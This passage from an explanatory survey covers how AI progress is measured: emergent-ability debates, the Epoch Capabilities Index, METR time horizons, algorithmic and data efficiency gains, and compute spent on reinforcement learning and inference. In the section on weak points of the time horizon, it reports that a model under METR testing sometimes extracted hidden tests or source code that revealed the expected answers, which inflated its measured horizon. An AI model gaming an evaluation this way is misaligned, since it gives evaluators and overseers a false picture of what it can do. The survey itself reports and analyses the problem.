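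They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. More than 92 percent of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and whether the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options. BIG-Bench also has almost 90,000 combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so some apparent jumps are probably due to chance.

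### Replies to the mirage argument

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss fell in small models while the scores stayed flat. They thought scoring without partial credit could at best partly explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

The most direct challenge is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). It reports results on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, at many stages of training. The probability of the correct answer and the Brier score both stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. If the scoring rule fully explained the bend, these continuous measures should have removed it. The bend may have remained because a model has to learn how multiple-choice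 questions work before its knowledge can affect the score.

Some tasks have a threshold that doesn't depend on the choice of metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. But the task is artificial, so we can't infer much from it about how many useful skills have a similar threshold.

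Models of the same size can also split into two groups, one that learns a skill and one that doesn't, because they started from different random parameters. The average over many runs can rise gradually even though each run either succeeds or fails. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists such split results among the discontinuities that remain when the metric changes. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models on continuous measures.

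Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some published jumps were illusions, not that real jumps are impossible. Their claim is well supported, particularly for arithmetic. But a jump isn't harmless or easy to predict just because the underlying curve is smooth. A program with one wrong token may not run, so exact match is often the score that matters to a user. To predict a jump, a forecaster also has to know which probability to track and how high it must get before the task succeeds. The loss curves of Wei and colleagues didn't show where the scores would start to rise.

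### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To build the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. When A equals D, the score is 50 percent. A program finds the values of A, D and s that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

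The scale has no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For GPT-4, the formula gives a WinoGrande score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83 percent, compared with the 87.5 percent that OpenAI reported.

To estimate what compute adds, Ho and colleagues used

A = k × ln(C) + b

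Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data, and k for the effect of compute. Within a family of models that share a method, b should stay about the same, so the slope gives k. The average k across the three Llama families was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or 37 percent of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This estimate is uncertain because each family has only four models and k ranges from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, so the gain from ten times the compute could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.46 units. The models in a family also differ mostly in size, so the estimate reflects the gain from a larger model and may miss some of the gain from more training text.

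Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, which at its launch put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten times the compute adds roughly 9 points on that scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

One number can't capture differences of that kind. The index also has the same gaps as its benchmarks, which lean toward mathematics and reasoning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

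### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

METR pays skilled programmers to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then typically runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

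ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are constants. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for many uses. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the tasks a model could do half the time were ones that models could do 80 percent of the time two doublings later. An 80 percent horizon is therefore about a quarter as long. With that gap, b equals ln 2 and the curve simplifies to

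p = h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but GPT-5 doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

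GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o3's about 110 minutes in the original study. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months.

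### Weak points of the time horizon

The longest horizons are the least certain, because there are few long tasks and people have rarely been timed doing them. When METR expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks.

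Small choices in the analysis now affect the estimates noticeably. METR (2026) reports that correcting one error in the curve fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident.

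Cheating by the models can have a much larger effect. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden tests or source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models, relating difficulty to human time with a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They didn't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, but they showed that part of the early growth reflects a smaller gain in ability than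 it appears to.

Finally, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR finds models do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result. It expects horizons for different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A working-week horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for a week.

### What ten times more compute buys

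Nobody in these studies measured time horizons on a family of models that differed only in compute, but there is an indirect way to estimate the effect. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × A − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, close to METR's figure, and 3 hours for GPT-5, somewhat above METR's figure for that model. Adding 0.39 to A multiplies the horizon by about 4, or by 2.8 to 5.5 across the range of slopes for the Llama families.

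| Measure | Effect of ten times the compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cuts the part above the floor by about a third | Corrected Chinchilla formula |
| Accuracy on one benchmark | From almost nothing to over 20 points, depending on the starting score | Worked example above |
| Ability score behind the ECI | Adds about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 points on the published index | Three Llama families |
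| Time horizon | Multiplies it by about 4 | Indirect, from the ability score |

The last figure is the least reliable, because the models used to derive the conversion formula differ in their methods as well as in compute. A method that helps with long tasks may hardly affect ordinary benchmark scores. Fourfold might therefore overstate the gain for a developer that only made its model larger.

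## How much of the progress came from algorithms and data

A developer can improve a model without extra compute by changing the network's design, the training procedure or the training data. Researchers usually express the improvement as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same performance. A method that needs a third as much training compute as an older one has a gain of 3×.

### Effective compute

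A training run's effective compute is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. It equals the run's physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP last year. This year it has four times as much compute, and its methods need only a third as much for the same result. The effective compute of the new run, in terms of last year's methods, is

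4 × 10²⁴ × 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is 12 times last year's. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for log 4 ÷ log 12, or 56 percent of the growth, and better methods for the rest.

This calculation assumes that a method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. On logarithmic axes, a better method would then shift the whole line of loss against compute to the left without making it steeper. The early estimates all relied on this assumption.

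### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained open-source versions of later image networks and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much computation per pass. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have made the same computation 11 times cheaper.

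AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Counting only those 62 passes would lower the gain to 30×.

By 2018 the gain from better methods was 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied it by the 300,000-fold growth that OpenAI had found in the compute used for the largest runs, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold in six years. Better methods account for about a fifth of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

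They thought this measurement understated the role of algorithms because it begins only when some system first reaches the chosen level of performance. Nobody knows how much compute the methods before AlexNet would have needed to match it. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier game-playing method, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

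### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

L = A/(N × gᵗ)ᵅ + B/(D × hᵗ)ᵝ

Here t is the time in years, and g and h are the yearly factors by which methods improve in their use of parameters and data. The formula leaves out the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of g × h a year when physical compute is constant.

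In the best fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. From 2014 to 2023, these gains compounded to about 22,000×. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Ho and colleagues also estimated that larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in perplexity between pairs of well-known models.

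The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the underlying data shows a gain even half as large. The analysis also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. The fit treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, although the estimate could also be too low.

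The 2025 estimate uses the ability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues had found that ability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At a constant amount of compute, the ability of leading models rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly saving is therefore

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6×

The estimate ranges from 1× to 50×, mostly because nobody knows the effect of compute precisely. The slope from Meta's Llama 2 models gives 4×, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of 9×.

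The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that methods become 10× more efficient each year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×, when later training stages such as reinforcement learning are included. But the essay also gives a reason to doubt this. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar.

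### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the estimated 22,000× gain in efficiency by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the changes since the LSTM, an older type of language network, together gave a gain of 7.9×, less than the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better training text and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

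They then tested whether the gains depend on scale by training LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with 2017-style components on the same web text, with at most 29 million parameters. For all three, the loss minus a floor of 1.9 fell as a power of compute.

| Network | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The LSTM's line is less steep, so it falls further behind as compute grows. To match a 2017-style Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.33. The Transformer's compute advantage grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The two Transformers have nearly the same slope, so the improvements between them save about the same share of compute at any scale.

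The Chinchilla rebalancing between parameters and text also matters more in larger runs, because Kaplan's rule departs further from the best split as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
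| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20×, less than the 32× from a decade of Moore's law. A university group with a small budget therefore gained far less from the same inventions than a large company did.

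The split between the first two rows is less certain than their product. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7× with the Chinchilla formula's original constants. The corrected constants give about 2.3×, which would raise the Transformer's gain enough to keep the product the same and leave the 88 percent unchanged.

The total is much less certain. The experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the compute in the table. The total also falls to 485× if the gap between the exponents is 25 percent smaller, and rises to 35,860× if it is 25 percent larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might not fall behind as fast.

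### How the baseline changes the measured rate

If a gain grows with scale, it can look like steady invention when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers for three years without changing its methods, while its compute grows about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage over LSTMs then grows 63 percent a year. The advantage over ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at about 2×. Starting from a round 1,000× over LSTMs, the gains would be:

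| Year | Gain over LSTMs | Gain over ordinary Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 4,330× | 2× |

An analyst would find rapid algorithmic progress using LSTMs as the baseline, but none using ordinary Transformers. Both measurements would be correct, though the progress measured against LSTMs would stop if compute stopped growing.

Scale inflates estimates of algorithmic progress less when new methods are compared with recent ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The first year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, a gain of 3.3×. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods do only as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5×. Davidson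 guesses that companies compare models over such short periods, and that scale therefore inflates their own estimates only slightly.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how fast training methods improve without scaling. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss, on fixed data, as quickly as possible. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. Some of the tricks work only at that model size, so even this rate may overstate the progress that carries over to larger models.

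### Better data against better models

None of these experiments tested changes in the training text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that such changes explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models. Millidge suspects that the older Llama 2 knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and kinds of internet spam, but nobody tests for that. Part of the gain from better data comes from no longer using compute to teach a model things nobody wants it to learn.

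Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress from algorithms and from data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit to much larger sets filtered by trained classifiers. They then trained models on combinations of the two, including old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data.

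Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would have been an unfair measure because it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44×, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

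This is consistent with the finding that the Transformer mattered most, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and the experiment therefore starts after the biggest change in network design. The experiments by Gundlach's group imply a gain of only 2.85× at small scale from 2019 to 2023, which fits well with 3.7× over a slightly longer period.

Patel and Han give several reasons why data quality might matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so useless text displaces useful text, while a large one can still learn from the good parts of a collection that contains a lot of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Developers train many current models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal number, up to 100 times as many by Patel and Han's account, so they would have to repeat a small, clean collection dozens of times. With that much repetition, a larger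 collection of lower average quality works better.

The choice of benchmarks may also make improvements in data look larger than they are. Gundlach notes that models trained on a filtered collection such as FineWeb-Edu may do well on a test because the collection resembles the test, and that part of its apparent advantage over GPT-2's text comes from repeating data less and choosing a better number of tokens. He estimates the gain from quality alone at roughly 2× to 4× over that period.

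| Estimate | What stays equal | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Accuracy on images | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, models up to 2025 | Ability across many benchmarks | 6× |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Loss, with size and data fixed | 1.6× |
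| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.9× |

The lower figures mostly come from small models or leave out better data. The highest figure comes from large models and benchmark scores, which capture some, but not all, of the gains from better data and later training stages. A severalfold gain each year at the frontier is plausible, but no experiment at that scale has confirmed it.

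### The falling price of a given score

The price of a given ability has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

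This price is what a customer pays for answers, so it can fall even when training becomes less efficient. For example, overtraining a small model uses extra training compute to make each answer cheaper. Training a small model on a large one's outputs can also make answers much cheaper, but the small model's training cost doesn't include the cost of the large one.

The price also reflects cheaper chips and the seller's profit. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall by a factor of 75 a year when models first reach a score, but only 4.7 a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive. A company can also lower the price by selling at a loss.

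In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these influences by looking only at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year for algorithms, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If chips also become 1.49× more cost-effective each year, the two together explain a fall of about 4.5×, and reaching 13× would take a further factor of 2.9. This split is rough because the figures come from different models and periods, but it shows why the 13× is not a rate of algorithmic progress.

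### What this means for the bitter lesson

Progress already seemed to depend on more than compute, contrary to the strictest version of the bitter lesson, and these results quantify how much other factors contributed. According to the 2024 estimate, a developer still using 2014 methods would have needed thousands of times more compute to match the models of 2023.

The results support Sutton's advice to work on general methods that keep improving with computation. The Transformer is the best-measured example so far, and its advantage over the LSTM grows as compute increases. Researchers also need compute to recognize such a method, since its advantage may look modest in a small test.

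This evidence has a selection problem. Gundlach says his group picked the improvements that had mattered most historically, which he calls "Bitter Lesson–pilled". Methods that stopped helping at larger scales had mostly dropped out of use by the time the group made its selection. Most of the smaller improvements it tested showed no sign of working better at larger scales.

Measuring progress by compute savings also undervalues work that makes larger runs possible. Patel and Han think enabling larger runs was the main contribution of research on models. As runs grow, the corrections to the parameters can explode or vanish, and chips run out of memory. A change that prevents these problems may save no compute in a small test, but without it a developer could not use a hundred thousand chips at all. In such cases, human ingenuity complements compute by making more of it useful.

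Better data is harder to fit into Sutton's argument, because choosing training text depends on people's judgment of what is worth knowing, even when a trained classifier does the sorting. If careful selection matters less in large models, it resembles the hand-built features of early computer vision, which helped most when data and compute were scarce. If it matters just as much in frontier models, human knowledge still contributes a great deal, through the training text instead of the program. An experiment like Patel and Han's at 10²³ FLOP or more could show which is true, but each run would take at least 10,000 times as much compute as theirs.

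## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

A developer can put extra compute into reinforcement learning (RL) or inference rather than pretraining. Extra inference compute lets the finished model work longer on each question. These two uses match the general methods Sutton named, learning and search.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The programs learned by playing against themselves and searched ahead before each move, so Jones could vary the compute for training and for play separately.

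He found that one could replace the other. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until the search could shrink no further:

search per move ∝ (training compute)^−1.2

The best split of compute between training and search depends on how much the program will play, because training happens once while search happens on every move. For a given playing strength, raising training compute by 1 percent lowers the search compute needed by 1.2 percent, so total compute is lowest when training uses 1.2 times as much as all the search the program will ever do. A program that will play millions of games should therefore get far more training than one built for a single match.

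### How developers train a reasoning model

OpenAI applied both uses of compute to language models with o1, in September 2024. It used RL to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. On AIME, a contest for strong high school mathematicians, OpenAI reported scores of 12 percent for GPT-4o and 74 percent for o1. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring program to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent, both in RL and in answering.

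OpenAI did not publish its recipe, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025 with its R1 model. The simplest version, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 and repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It adds an equally weighted reward for following the required format.
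3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (leaving out the format reward), so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

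R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a second round of RL. DeepSeek reported that the later training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 percent of what DeepSeek-V3 had needed.

DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search but gave it up. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the company couldn't train a reliable network to judge half-finished solutions. R1 instead searches within the text it writes, trying an approach, checking it and starting again if it fails. This fits Sutton's argument fairly well, because R1 learned to search this way without being programmed to.

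### A small model that works longer

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using more computation to answer a question with using a larger model. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics problems. The model could write many solutions in parallel, with a second, trained model selecting the best, or it could revise one solution several times.

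Easy problems benefited most from revision, since the first attempt was usually close. Hard ones also needed some parallel attempts, to find a different approach. Too much search on easy problems made the results worse, because it turned up bad solutions that the judge scored highly. By choosing the method according to a problem's difficulty, Snell and colleagues needed about a quarter of the compute to match the usual approach of picking the best of many samples.

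They then asked when a developer should use a small model for longer instead of training one 14 times as large on the same text. The answer follows from the 6 FLOP per parameter per token needed in training and the 2 needed in use. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and U tokens generated in use, total compute is 6ND + 2NU. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the small one can spend k times as much on each answer for the same total, where

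k = M + 3 × (D/U) × (M − 1)

| Tokens generated in use, per training token | Compute per answer the small model can afford (M = 14) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

Within a fixed compute budget, a small model can make hundreds of attempts at each problem if it is rarely used, but only about 16 if it is heavily used. On problems that the small model sometimes solved without extra attempts, adding them could make it outperform the larger model. On the hardest problems, extra attempts helped very little, and using the compute for pretraining worked better.

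### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

RL long had nothing like the scaling laws for pretraining. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The pass rate on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on RL, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and has a B of 1:

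| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.6% |
| 1 | 40.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 59.6% |

Going from 1 to 10 adds 16 points, and going from 10 to 100 adds about 3. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and predicted the second half accurately. Most changes to the method affected only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the network's last layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

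The RL and pretraining curves are more alike than they look. Near the top of the S-curve, the gap to the ceiling A shrinks as a power of compute, much as loss approaches its floor in the Chinchilla formula. But RL runs have come close to their ceilings at a scale developers can already afford. Each ceiling is also specific to one starting model and one set of problems. In the same experiments, a larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's best result with about a sixth of the RL compute.

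Some of the ceiling may come from pretraining. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models up to hundreds of tries at each problem. Models trained with RL did better on the first try, but the base models solved more problems with many tries. RL had apparently made the models better at choosing solutions they could already produce. Pachocki similarly says that AI methods in general are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. The models Yue and colleagues tested had received little RL by the standards of late 2026, so longer training may do more.

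### Same loss, higher scores

The best evidence that the new methods worked comes from a group of OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for thinking that loss misses much of what makes models capable. The loss figures and the scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (AECI) appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the last column comes from Epoch AI.

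| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points on one index and 18 on the other, while loss barely changed. The Llama models suggest that ten times the training compute adds about 9 points. At that rate, a developer would have needed 100 to 300 times as much compute to get the same gain from scaling up alone. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. But o3 also writes far more text per answer than GPT-4o, and these figures can't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the longer answers.

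OpenAI doesn't disclose which pretrained model each product is built on. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* infers it from prices and each model's knowledge cutoff. The nearly equal losses suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were built on closely related pretrained models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same loss, according to oaoage, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

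### Two trend lines

Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points higher and rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the other line. In a study of open models, Ivanov cites a newer estimate that the leading models improve by 16.6 points a year.

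The extra growth did not come from larger training runs. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, a 2025 essay by Epoch AI, estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling training compute should add about 4 points, but o3 scores 21 points above GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It had on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The first three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and RL works best, so models may have improved less at writing or legal advice.

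The timing doesn't fit exactly, because an earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change at April 2024, five months before o1's release, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to 15. Few models set records around then, so the date is uncertain. RL, longer answers and written-out reasoning also arrived within months of one another, and it's impossible to tell from the trend alone which mattered most.

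### One speedup per company

A record line follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide each company's own trend. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year, but it also became about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping to write the code for new models. On nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic may instead have reached large-scale RL a year later than OpenAI. If so, the industry's pace doubled once, at different times in different companies, rather than twice.

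Epoch AI's scores partly support this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), then by about 21 points a year to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). But in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a reasoning model, had already scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor. Anthropic evidently got some of the benefit earlier, and a few models per company are not enough to date a change precisely.

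The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company can adopt large-scale RL only once, but agents that speed up research could keep getting better.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's essay attributes this to the returns on reinforcement learning (RL).

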